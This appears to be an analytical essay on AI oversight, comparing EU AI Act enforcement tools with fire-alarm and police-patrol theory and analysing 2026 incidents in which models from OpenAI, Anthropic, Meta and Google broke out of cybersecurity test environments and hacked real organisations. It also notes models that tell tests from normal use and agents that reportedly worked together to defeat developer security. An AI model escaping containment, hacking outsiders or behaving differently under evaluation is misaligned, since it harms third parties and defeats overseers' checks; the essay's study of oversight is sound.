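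People who want stricter oversight have the opposite complaint, that an official designation could give companies a reputation they haven't earned. Both laws require the agency to state publicly that it endorses nobody, but AB 1405 also requires auditors to include their registration number in advertisements, where many readers will probably take it for an endorsement. If companies start to boast of audits whose findings the public can't read, the scheme will have much the same weakness that Responsible Care had in its early years.

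California may still add what is missing. The recitals of the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) mention AI agents that worked together to defeat their developers' security. The order asks for recommendations by 16 November on whether to require verifiers inside the largest developers' laboratories, outside checks of safety reports, and an independently tested emergency switch for the most advanced models. The verifiers would be much like the embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised. Together with the outside checks, they would bring companies under regular inspection.

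The order also bears on whether AI companies are hostages of each other. Asianet Newsable links it to recent security incidents, including the July attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents took part. The measures under consideration would apply to all large developers, so one company's failure has already made stricter rules more likely for its competitors. That gives careful companies a reason to want the others inspected. But an AI company can also win customers from a rival that has had an accident, which a power company could hardly do in 1979. A company that expects to gain customers this way has less reason to help its rivals avoid accidents.

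## Inspections and complaints under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act lets a public authority, the European Commission, inspect the most important models, whereas California lets AI companies choose their own auditors. The Commission has too few experts to examine everything, so it can pick models to inspect or wait for complaints and investigate those. Political scientists have argued about this choice since the 1980s, mostly with the US Congress in mind.

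### Police patrols and fire alarms

McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguish two kinds of oversight. In police-patrol oversight, the overseer inspects a sample of activity on its own initiative. In fire-alarm oversight, it waits for affected parties to complain and then acts. Congress can set up alarms by, for example, making agencies announce their plans and giving interested groups a right to comment or sue. The paper argues that Congress had mostly chosen fire-alarm oversight of federal agencies. Many scholars had thought Congress was neglecting its duty to supervise them, because its committees seemed to do little systematic checking.

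Legislators have good reasons to prefer alarms. Patrols spend most of their time on decisions that turn out to be fine, whereas alarms leave the watching to the affected parties. A legislator who solves a constituent's problem also gets credit. And officials who know somebody may complain have a reason to behave even if nobody does.

But an alarm works only under certain conditions. Suppose that a bank's software wrongly turns down loan applicants.

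1. The applicant has to notice a harm.
2. He has to trace it to the software and not to, say, his own finances.
3. He has to think that a complaint is worth the time and risk.
4. The complaint has to reach somebody with the power and the time to respond.

The share of harms that the overseer deals with through the alarm is the product of the four probabilities. If each is 60 percent, that share is only 13 percent.

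### Who sounds the alarm, and who answers it

Later researchers accepted much of this argument but pointed out that people who complain have a stake in the outcome, so their reports aren't necessarily credible. Bawn (1994), in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, adds that complainants usually have more extreme preferences than the overseer. For example, a polluter wants weaker rules than most legislators do, while people exposed to the pollution want stricter ones.

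*Designing Bureaucratic Accountability* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) examines when a legislator can learn from informants. Any informant has an opportunity to lie, so the legislator needs to know whether they also have a motive. In the paper's model, an informant can be credible because she shares the legislator's aims, gave something up to speak, or would be penalized for lying.

Honest complaints can mislead too. *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon, 2021) illustrates an argument by the economist Canice Prendergast with the example of students, who complain about grades that are too low but never about grades that are too high. An overseer who relies on complaints therefore hears about only one kind of error. Chatbot users probably behave the same way. They may complain if a chatbot refuses a harmless request, but hardly any will complain that it helped them do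 something dangerous.

Cameron and Gordon also describe a model in which judges dissent to alert the Supreme Court to a bad ruling. A judge who does this over trivial matters teaches the Court to ignore her, which resembles alert fatigue among hospital staff. Seifter (2018) found a different problem in American state agencies, which often lack the watchdog groups and reporters who follow federal agencies.

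A justified alarm achieves nothing if the overseer is too busy to respond. Hall and Miler (2008) argue in *What Happens After the Alarm?* that the central problem is legislators' limited time and expertise. They interviewed lobbyists about a 1997 dispute over American air-quality standards. Lobbyists gave information and assistance to legislators who already agreed with them, and those legislators then intervened more. Health and environmental groups did this successfully, but industry groups had an advantage that their campaign contributions didn't explain. Hall and Miler acknowledge that this is a single case, but it suggests that an understaffed overseer will respond most readily to whoever can do part of its work.

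Alarms haven't replaced patrols in Congress either. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) note that its committees spend considerable resources on monitoring agencies.

### Four tools in the AI Act

The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models, which other companies build into chatbots, agents and other products. All providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also deal with systemic risks. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), these include cyberattacks, loss of control and help with chemical or biological weapons.

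| Tool | Who supplies the information | Kind of oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint, Article 89 | A company that builds on the model | Fire alarm |
| Qualified alert, Article 90 | The Commission's scientific panel | Fire alarm run by experts |
| Information request, Article 91 | The model's own provider | The company's report on itself |
| Evaluation, Article 92 | The AI Office or experts it appoints | Police patrol, with conditions |

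A company that builds on a model (a "downstream provider" under the Act) is well placed to notice that the documentation is missing or wrong, but it has less reason to complain. If its complaint succeeds, every competitor that uses the model benefits too, while the company has annoyed a supplier it depends on. It could also switch to another model instead. So one would expect too few complaints, especially from small companies.

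Ordinary users can't fill the gap. Article 85 allows anyone to complain, and the AI Office has an online tool for these complaints, but Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that the tool doesn't cover the duties of general-purpose model providers. Employees and contractors can report anonymously through a separate tool. They can often meet the first two conditions better than any victim, because they may see a fault before it has harmed anyone and know where it comes from.

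The scientific panel has 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission. The official text on the Commission's *Article 90* page allows the panel to send an alert if it suspects that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or is powerful enough to fall under the stricter rules. At least a simple majority of the members, or 31 of the 60, must agree to the alert, according to the rule reproduced in Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*.

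The majority rule should prevent the panel from raising false alarms, and the experts have less of a personal stake than a downstream company does. But their smaller stake also removes the main advantage of fire-alarm oversight, which is that people watch for problems that would harm them. Someone on the panel has to spend unrewarded hours collecting evidence and then persuade 30 colleagues.

An information request differs from an inspection because the Commission relies on the company's own account. Lupia and McCubbins observed that the party under supervision usually has the best information and may be reluctant to share it. The Act addresses this by fining providers that ignore a request or give a misleading answer. The fine can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion risks up to €600 million. The threat still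 depends on the chance that somebody discovers a false answer, and the Commission's surest way to discover one is to test the model.

Article 92 allows the Commission to run such tests only if the provider's answers were insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks in the most advanced models, in particular after an alert from the panel. The Commission can demand access to the model to do so. The tools therefore often form a sequence, from a complaint or alert to an information request, then an evaluation, and possibly an order to fix the model. A complaint or alert saves the AI Office the work of finding the problem, but its experts still have to carry out the later steps.

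### What the Commission has used so far

The Commission has had these powers since 2 August 2026, although models that were on the market before August 2025 have longer to comply. It sent its first requests for information within weeks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mätzler's law firm represents model providers, so he may have seen the requests.

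Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One went to an undisclosed group of companies, including some leading developers, and covered safety, security, outside evaluations and how the companies monitor their models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, but said the questions concerned safety and security. The two sets may have overlapped. According to Mätzler, providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions.

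The letters were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that companies don't have to answer "simple" requests about certain AI systems, but can be fined for ignoring a request about a general-purpose model. A request doesn't imply that the company has broken the law.

The choice of training-data summaries fits Hall and Miler's account, because publishers and other rights holders are well organised and have pressed for them. The choice could also be explained by how easy the summaries are to check. Anyone can see in a minute whether a company has published one, while specialists need weeks to judge whether a model could escape its developer's control.

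After the summer's incidents with OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said on 11 September that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). As far as is publicly known, by early December the Commission had taken none of these measures and had used only one of the four tools, information requests. Four months is a short time for a regulator, and an evaluation could well remain confidential until the Commission reached a decision.

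### Forty experts and more than thirty models

The AI Office has more than 140 staff, but most of them do work other than oversight, such as promoting AI research and industry. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, gave that total in a parliamentary reply and put the AI safety unit at over 40 people, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. In May 2024, the Commission had announced a plan to employ more than 140 people, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140*, so it took about two years to reach that number.

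The EU AI Office struggled to fill senior posts. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the office had recruited some excellent researchers but still lacked a head of the safety unit and a lead scientific adviser. Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, has since become lead scientific adviser, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

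The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 such models by June 2025. On that count, the safety unit has little more than one person per model, though some of those models may no longer be in use and developers have released many others since.

Suppose a thorough evaluation takes five people three months (an invented figure). Forty people could then do 32 a year, or about one for each model on Epoch's list, if they took no leave and did no other work, such as reading replies to information requests or answering companies' questions. But developers now release new versions every few months, so a model may already have a successor by the time the office finishes testing it.

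In 2025, the Commission sought outside help by inviting bids for about €9 million of technical assistance with AI safety over three years. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The safety unit would have to quadruple to reach that number, although people in other units, such as lawyers, also do some of this work.

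### A patrol and an alarm with the same reach

Some invented numbers help to compare the two methods. Imagine software that makes a million decisions a year, of which 2 percent harm somebody. A patrol checks 1 percent of all decisions at random. Under an alarm system, 20 percent of the victims notice the harm, 10 percent of those complain, and officials examine half the complaints. The alarm then reaches 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 1 percent of harms, the same share as the patrol. (Assume for now that officials recognise every harm they look at and that all complaints are justified.)

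| | At first | Ten times the volume, same staff |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Harmful decisions | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| Decisions that the patrol checks | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Harms that the patrol finds | 200 (1%) | 200 (0.1%) |
| Complaints | 400 | 4,000 |
| Complaints that officials examine | 200 (50%) | 200 (5%) |
| Harms that the alarm reaches | 200 (1%) | 200 (0.1%) |

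The left column shows why legislators like alarms. The patrol takes 10,000 checks to find 200 harms, while the alarm finds the same number by examining 200 complaints. The alarm therefore takes less time overall as long as examining a complaint takes less than fifty times as long as a routine check.

When volume grows tenfold, complaint handling and inspections each cover only a tenth of the share of cases they covered before. The shortfall in complaint handling becomes public, because 3,800 people are waiting for an answer instead of 200, and some of them will contact a newspaper. Inspections have no queue, so nobody outside sees that they now cover only one decision in a thousand.

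The patrol is still better at measuring the error rate. As in the TikTok example, its random sample of 10,000 works just as well after the volume has grown. But if complaints double, the software may have become worse, or more victims may have found the complaint form.

A tiny reach is also less hopeless than it looks if one case is enough to reveal a fault in the software, because officials can then stop the harm for everyone. If a fault harms m people and the system reaches a share s of harms, the chance of finding at least one case is

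1 − (1 − s)^m

When s is 1 percent and a fault harms 100 people, the chance of finding the fault is 63 percent. After the growth in volume, s is 0.1 percent, but a common fault now harms 1,000 people, so the chance of finding it is still 63 percent. The chance of finding a rare fault that still harms only 100 people falls to just under 10 percent. Overloaded overseers will therefore keep finding common faults but increasingly miss rare ones, which may be more serious.

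### When AI writes the complaints

AI makes complaining easier, which should help with the third condition. Suppose that half of the people who notice a harm now complain, instead of 10 percent. In the left column of the table, complaints rise from 400 to 2,000, but officials still examine only 200, which covers 1 percent of harms, as before. If AI also produces 2,000 unfounded complaints that look just as credible, officials spend half their time on those and examine only 0.5 percent of harms.

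Evidence suggests that AI has changed how complaints are written, and perhaps who writes them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, an American agency, passes people's complaints on to banks and credit bureaus. In *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, Weixin Liang and colleagues (2025) examined about 687,000 of these complaints and estimated that AI had helped write roughly 18 percent of the text by late 2024. The bureau reported that complaints rose from about 1.7 million in 2023 to 3.2 million in 2024. AI can't explain most of that rise, since many people who used it would have complained anyway, and most complaints concerned credit reports, which companies have long disputed in bulk for customers.

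Applications to Australia's Fair Work Commission, which handles disputes such as unfair dismissal, grew from about 32,000 in 2022–23 to about 44,000 in 2024–25. Its president, Adam Hatcher, has named AI tools as a likely reason, but new employment laws also added to its work, so the figures don't isolate AI's share. One applicant in 2025 had used ChatGPT to prepare a claim about a dismissal some two and a half years earlier, though the deadline was 21 days. The employer still had to respond, and a member of the commission had to write a decision explaining why the case could not go ahead.

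Courts have to deal with invented precedents as well. In June 2025, the High Court in London criticised a claim against a Qatari bank in which 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist. By November 2025, Damien Charlotin, a French legal researcher, had listed more than 500 cases worldwide in which a court dealt with material that AI had made up. His list counts only false citations that somebody caught, not the total number of filings. AI can generate a false citation in a few seconds, but a clerk or an opposing lawyer may search for an hour before concluding that the case doesn't exist.

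These figures don't justify making complaints difficult again. AI can help people who write badly or can't afford a lawyer to explain real grievances, and these people were probably under-represented before. The sensible response is to ask for facts that officials can check quickly. The AI Office's complaint tool already requires a name, contact details and a description of the incident, which should discourage some bulk filing. Its whistleblower tool can't require a name without defeating its purpose, so it is more exposed to bulk filing.

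### What each method misses

Complaints depend on what victims can see, and inspections on what inspectors can recognise. Both vary from fault to fault, but the comparison has so far treated all faults alike. The next table applies the same formula to three faults that each harm 100 people, at the original volume. It assumes that a victim's complaint describes the fault well enough for officials to understand it.

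| Fault | Chance that the patrol finds it | Chance that the alarm finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary: 20% of victims notice, inspectors always recognise it | 63% | 63% |
| Hidden: 1% of victims notice, inspectors always recognise it | 63% | 5% |
| Unexpected: 20% of victims notice, inspectors recognise it in 1 case out of 20 | 5% | 63% |

Some harms are visible only in the totals. Suppose a hiring program lowers women's chance of a job offer from 10 to 8 percent. Among 1,000 female applicants, about 20 lose an offer they would otherwise have had, but none of the 920 who get no offer can tell whether she is one of them. An inspector with the records of all the applicants could find the difference in an afternoon. Other harms are visible but too small for any one person to complain about. If a chatbot wastes two minutes for each of a million people, nobody will spend an hour filing a complaint.

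Complaints may also come too late for the worst risks of advanced models. The AI Office can't wait for affected parties to complain that a model helped somebody make a biological weapon. This is the best argument for spending the Office's limited staff time on evaluations, even though complaints usually lead to a proven fault with less work.

Patrols have the opposite weakness, because inspectors look for what is on their list. Regulators tested Volkswagen's diesel cars as the rules required, but the cars passed for years because their software detected the test and cut emissions while it lasted. The fraud began to come to light after researchers at West Virginia University drove some of the cars on ordinary roads and, in 2014, reported far higher emissions. Some AI models can also tell a test from normal use, so an evaluation may measure how a model behaves when it appears to be under inspection.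 The AI Office could repeat its tests under conditions closer to ordinary use, but it still depends on customers or employees to notice and report faults that nobody has thought to test for.

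## The 2026 test failures and how separate efforts combine

The AI Office needs tests to find out what an advanced model can do, but a badly contained test can itself do damage. In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into the computers of real organisations during security tests that should have stayed inside a simulation. Each company had its own safety staff, and all four used the same contractor. The protection that separate efforts give depends on how they combine. An accident may take only one careless company, even if the others are careful, but it may also be noticed by a single alert engineer.

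### Who noticed, and when the public heard

The first alarm came from a victim, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The intrusion lasted from 9 to 13 July, when the company's security team cut off the attacker, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement and disclosed it on 16 July, without knowing who was behind it. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* covers statements from both Hugging Face and OpenAI.

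*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI worked out that it was responsible. On 16 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether it was affected. Four days later, it asked for help cancelling some Hugging Face credentials it had found in its own investigation. Hugging Face had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same attack. OpenAI (2026) announced this on 21 July.

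Anthropic then searched its old tests for similar incidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. The earliest dated from April. Three organisations were affected, and the two that Anthropic had reached hadn't noticed anything. All six runs involved test environments from Irregular, a company that builds security tests for AI developers.

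Other companies had also used Irregular. On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI that an OpenAI model had broken into a real website, and OpenAI (2026) made this public on 4 August. Meta confirmed its case the next day, after a press report, as Pardesi, Sultan and Dey reported. Google confirmed three break-ins on 18 September, also after a press report, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*.

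| Company and test | When it happened | Organisations broken into | Who found it | When the company made it public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, internal test | 9–13 July | Hugging Face | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 21 July |
| Anthropic, with Irregular | From April | Three | Anthropic | 30 July |
| OpenAI, with Irregular | Not stated | One | Irregular | 4 August |
| Meta, with Irregular | Not stated | One | Apparently Irregular | 5 August |
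| Google, with Irregular | May | Three | Apparently Irregular | 18 September |

The third column adds up to nine organisations, but the true number may be lower because models from several of Irregular's customers attacked the same real target, according to its post *Addressing Recent Incidents*. The post traces the problem to a single test scenario, whereas Anthropic describes three different ones. The Record pointed out that Irregular also didn't give the total number of incidents.

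Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* adds that OpenAI's agents also broke into RubyGems, a service for sharing software, in May. Anthropic has since reported a fourth incident, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

Google knew about its case for about seven weeks before confirming it. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that the company saw no need for public disclosure. According to Engadget, Google reasoned that the break-ins had caused no harm and that the model had stopped by itself each time. By then Irregular had already told the other affected developers about the fault, so Google's silence probably did them little harm. But regulators, smaller developers and other testing firms could also have learned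 from the case. A company that discloses an accident bears all the embarrassment while others get most of the benefit, so companies would probably disclose too little.

### The lowest, the highest or the total

The economist Jack Hirshleifer showed in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983) how free riding depends on the way contributions combine. The amount of a public good provided can depend on the lowest contribution (weakest-link), the total (summation) or the highest (best-shot).

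His example of weakest-link is a low-lying island where every resident owns a stretch of coast and decides how high to build the dike on it. The sea comes in over the lowest dike, so building higher than the neighbours adds no protection, while building lower exposes everyone to flooding, including the resident who did it. If the residents are much alike, nobody gains by doing less than the others, so free riding is mild. But they might all expect one dike to be low and therefore all build low.

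For best-shot, he imagined several anti-missile batteries defending a city against one incoming missile. One hit saves everybody and a second adds nothing, so each owner would like another to pay for an effective battery, and free riding is worst in this case. Under summation, every contribution adds something, but people stop contributing when their own share of the benefit no longer covers the cost, and the shortfall grows with group size.

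### Five laboratories and one contractor

Containment seems to work like the island's dikes. Suppose that five laboratories each run a risky test and contain it with probability 0.95. If their failures are independent, the chance that all five succeed is 0.95⁵, or about 0.77. If all five instead rely on one equally reliable contractor, who either succeeds for all of them or fails for all of them, that chance is 0.95.

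| | Five separate set-ups | One shared contractor |
|---|---|---|
| All five contain their tests | 77% | 95% |
| Exactly one fails | 20% | 0% |
| All five fail | 1 in 3.2 million | 5% |
| Average number of failures | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Sharing a contractor makes a year without accidents more likely, which is surprising after what happened at Irregular. But when a shared contractor fails, all its clients are affected at once. Whether sharing is better than using separate contractors depends on how the harm grows with the number of failures. If five failures do exactly five times as much harm as one, the two arrangements are equally bad on average. Sharing is worse if simultaneous failures do more harm than that, for instance because the same few experts have to deal with all of them. It is better if the first accident does most of the harm, by turning the public against the whole industry.

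Real laboratories use both in-house and outside testing. OpenAI did, and it had accidents in both. If the five laboratories keep their separate set-ups and add a contractor, the chance that nothing fails drops from 0.77 to 0.77 × 0.95, or about 0.74, because the contractor can also fail.

The same reasoning applies to single test runs. Six of Anthropic's 141,006 runs went wrong, or about one in 23,500. To have a 95 percent chance of avoiding any accident over that many runs, the failure rate per run would have to be below one in 2.7 million. This calculation treats the runs as independent, though four of the six affected the same organisation in the same exercise. Irregular stresses that fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations went wrong. That would be an excellent rate for most work, but it is too high for something a company does a hundred thousand times.

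### Where containment is not a weakest link

The weakest-link model describes containment well if the aim is to have no serious accidents, but it describes the amount of damage less well. Once the sea has come over one dike, a second breach adds little damage, whereas each break-in of 2026 harmed separate victims. A careful laboratory therefore still prevents some harm when another is careless.

ComplexDiscovery, a legal-technology publication, warns against treating the four incidents as the same kind of escape. In OpenAI's internal test, its models got past a barrier that was in place, while in Irregular's tests the barrier was missing by mistake. Better work by Irregular could not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

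Within one laboratory, containment can be the opposite of a weakest-link problem, because a test may have several layers of protection and any one of them may be enough. Anthropic says that checking the set-up beforehand, watching the logs during the tests or reading them more thoroughly afterwards could have prevented its incidents or made them less likely. If three layers each catch 70 percent of problems independently, only 2.7 percent get past all three. But each layer also gives people an excuse to neglect the others. If the laboratory assumes that the contractor has checked the set-up, and the contractor assumes that the laboratory is watching the logs, neither may be happening.

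Anthropic attributes its incidents partly to a misunderstanding with Irregular, which is consistent with this but doesn't prove that either side relied on the other to save effort. Some protection was missing by design, since testers switch off normal safeguards to measure what a model can do. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* finds that guardrails OpenAI uses in its public products would have detected the attack.

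### Finding the fault

Discovery is closer to best-shot, because one person who finds a fault can tell everyone. Suppose that five evaluators each have a 30 percent chance of finding a given flaw. If they search independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83

These five independent searches, though, combine much as in summation rather than best-shot, because the others add to the 30 percent chance that the best evaluator has alone. Discovery becomes best-shot when the searches overlap so much that the best evaluator finds everything the others would have found. In the extreme case, five evaluators with the same tools and habits have only a 30 percent chance together. The duplicate reports that Linux receives suggest that searches of the same code with the same AI models overlap a good deal, but probably not completely.

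The events of July show how valuable one discovery can be. OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to start its review two days later. That review exposed the fault at Irregular, which then notified the other developers. Within about two weeks, this sequence had uncovered accidents at three companies besides OpenAI.

The months before July look more like Hirshleifer's prediction about free riding. Anthropic's first incident happened in April and Google's in May. The developers, the organisations whose systems the models entered, and Irregular all had some chance of noticing, but apparently none did until late July. If someone had found the April case at once and told the others, Irregular could probably have repaired its tests before Google's models ran in them.

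Another possible explanation, besides free riding, is that the incidents were hard to spot. Irregular points out that the logs of a hacking test are full of expected attacks, and that the incidents usually began hundreds of steps into a run. The UK's AI Security Institute did much better in a test of its own, according to OpenAI. Models from OpenAI and another developer went beyond the limits of a test that started on 25 July. The institute's monitoring picked up unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. So these logs can reveal a problem quickly, at least when it involves moving a lot of data.

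The best-shot model also fits badly because a discovery protects nobody until someone acts on it. If five evaluators together have a 0.83 chance of finding a flaw but the company acts on only half of what they find, the chance of a repair is about 0.42. A sixth evaluator would raise it only to 0.44, while getting the company to act on 80 percent of the findings would raise it to 0.67. Hugging Face found the attack and shut it out of its own network, but only OpenAI could stop what was causing it.

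### Reading 141,006 test runs

Reviewing many decisions is the best example of summation, because ten reviewers can read about ten times as many logs as one. Anthropic's staff would have needed about 23,500 hours to review all 141,006 runs at ten minutes each. They found all three incidents within two days, so software must have done most of the sorting.

Sorting by software still leaves work for people. If a detector caught 99 percent of bad runs and wrongly flagged 1 percent of good ones, then among 141,006 runs with six bad ones it would flag about 1,410 good runs and probably all six bad ones. At half an hour per flagged run, checking them would take about 700 hours, or a month's work for four or five full-time staff. A detector may do worse on logs in which nearly everything looks like an attack, but more reviewers can still finish the job.

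Summation applies only if one reviewer's hour is as useful as another's, which is roughly true of simple checks. It doesn't apply if the bad run is so subtle that only the best reviewer would recognise it, which makes the work partly best-shot. It also doesn't apply if the extra reviewers just click "approve", as many did at the software company in He and colleagues' study.

### What people do in the laboratory

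Glenn Harrison and Hirshleifer tested these predictions in a 1989 experiment in which pairs of people played for money. Free riding varied across the games in roughly the expected order. Pairs in the weakest-link game contributed close to the amount that was best for both, while players in the best-shot game often left the other to pay.

Vesna Prasnikar and Alvin Roth's 1992 best-shot game, based on the earlier design, shows why. Each unit of the public good cost 82 cents. The first unit was worth $1.00 to each player, and each further unit was worth five cents less than the one before, so the fourth was worth 85 cents and the fifth 80. A player who expects nothing from the other therefore buys four units, which are worth $3.70 and cost $3.28, and earns 42 cents. The other player gets the full $3.70 without paying. When one player moved first and both knew the payoffs, most first movers learned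 within ten rounds to contribute nothing.

In a weakest-link game with the same prices, neither player could gain from the other's four units without buying four as well. This result is encouraging, but it may hold only for small groups. In 1990, John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil ran a similar game with groups of 14 to 16 people. Contributions fell to the lowest possible level within ten rounds, even though everyone would have earned more at the highest level. Most pairs who kept playing together did reach the highest level. Five AI laboratories are closer in number to a pair than to a group of sixteen, and they can talk to each other. But they also compete, which the players didn't, and they stand to lose more than a few dollars from a mistake.

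### When the parties are unequal

Players in these games usually face identical prices, but laboratories differ in how much an accident would cost them. In *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004), the economist Hal Varian let each party have its own benefit and cost. If v is what avoiding a failure is worth to a party, c is the cost of one unit of its effort and P(x) is the chance that the system works at effort x, a party whose effort decides the result keeps working until

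v × P′(x) = c

where P′(x) is how much one more unit of effort adds to that chance. With the convenient formula P(x) = 1 − e^(−x), this means that it stops once the chance of failure has fallen to c / v.

Suppose that c is 1 for all five laboratories and that v is 20 for one, 10 for three and 5 for the last.

| How efforts combine | Whose effort decides | Chance of failure if each looks after itself | Chance of failure that is best for all five together |
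|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest-link | The laboratory with v = 5 | 20% | 9% |
| Summation | The laboratory with v = 20 | 5% | 2% |
| Best-shot | The laboratory with v = 20 | 5% | 2% |

The third column gives the best outcome that can last without an agreement. In the weakest-link case, all five laboratories could settle on even less effort. In the best-shot case, a laboratory with v = 10 might end up doing the work, leaving a 10 percent chance of failure. That outcome could last because the laboratory with the highest v would have to start from scratch to improve on it.

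If v were 10 for everybody, the weakest-link row would show 10 percent in both columns, which matches Hirshleifer's view that free riding is mild there. But when v differs between laboratories, the one that cares least sets the level, and the others cannot raise it by working harder.

In Varian's model, the parties know each other's costs and benefits and share the consequences of a failure, but the victims in 2026 were mostly outsiders. A laboratory that ignores losses at a company like Hugging Face uses a lower v than it should, so even the outcome in the last column carries too much risk. Legal liability can correct this. Varian finds that a negligence rule, which makes a party pay if it fell below a required standard of care, can bring everyone up to the best level of care.

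### Raise the lowest, fund the best or add more

These differences matter to anyone deciding where to direct money or authority for oversight. In the weakest-link case, both should go to the worst performer. If four laboratories each contain their tests with probability 0.95 and a fifth does so with probability 0.80, all five succeed with probability 0.65. Improving the fifth to 0.90 raises this to 0.73, but making one of the other four perfect raises it only to 0.69.

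The other laboratories may even gain by paying for this. In Varian's model with the numbers above, each laboratory must put in about 0.8 more units of effort to cut the chance of failure from 20 to 9 percent. The laboratory with v = 5 gains only about 0.55 from this, so it would refuse. The laboratory with v = 20 gains about 2.2, so it could cover the first laboratory's shortfall by itself and still come out ahead.

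It is hard to find out who the weak point is. Four leading developers trusted Irregular with their most dangerous tests, so they presumably didn't think it was Irregular. Somebody has to check every test environment, including the contractor's, before a risky run. An outside expert quoted in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) said that keeping models off the internet was a matter of "basic control measures", which suggests that a short list of required checks would help. Semafor also reported that Irregular had cut off internet access for all the models it tests. That is safer, but Irregular argues that some tests need controlled access to be realistic, so a minimum standard that banned all internet access would make those tests less informative.

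For discovery, the usual advice to fund one strong team instead of several mediocre ones is right if the teams' searches overlap. Suppose a strong team has a 60 percent chance of finding a flaw and each weaker team has a 30 percent chance. Weaker teams that all search the same way still have only a 30 percent chance together, but three that search independently have a 66 percent chance. A funder should therefore back a single strong team only for problems that one method can find, and otherwise fund teams that work differently. Either way, a team needs access and somebody who has to respond to its findings, and embedding evaluators might provide both.

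For review, a funder can buy more hours wherever they are cheapest, until another hour costs more than the errors it catches. Merging duplicates before anyone reads them, as Akrites plans to do with security reports, has the same effect as adding reviewers. In 2006, Ross Anderson and Tyler Moore drew a similar lesson for software companies from Varian's analysis. They recommended fewer but better programmers, because one careless programmer can introduce a flaw, and more testers, because testers' efforts add up.
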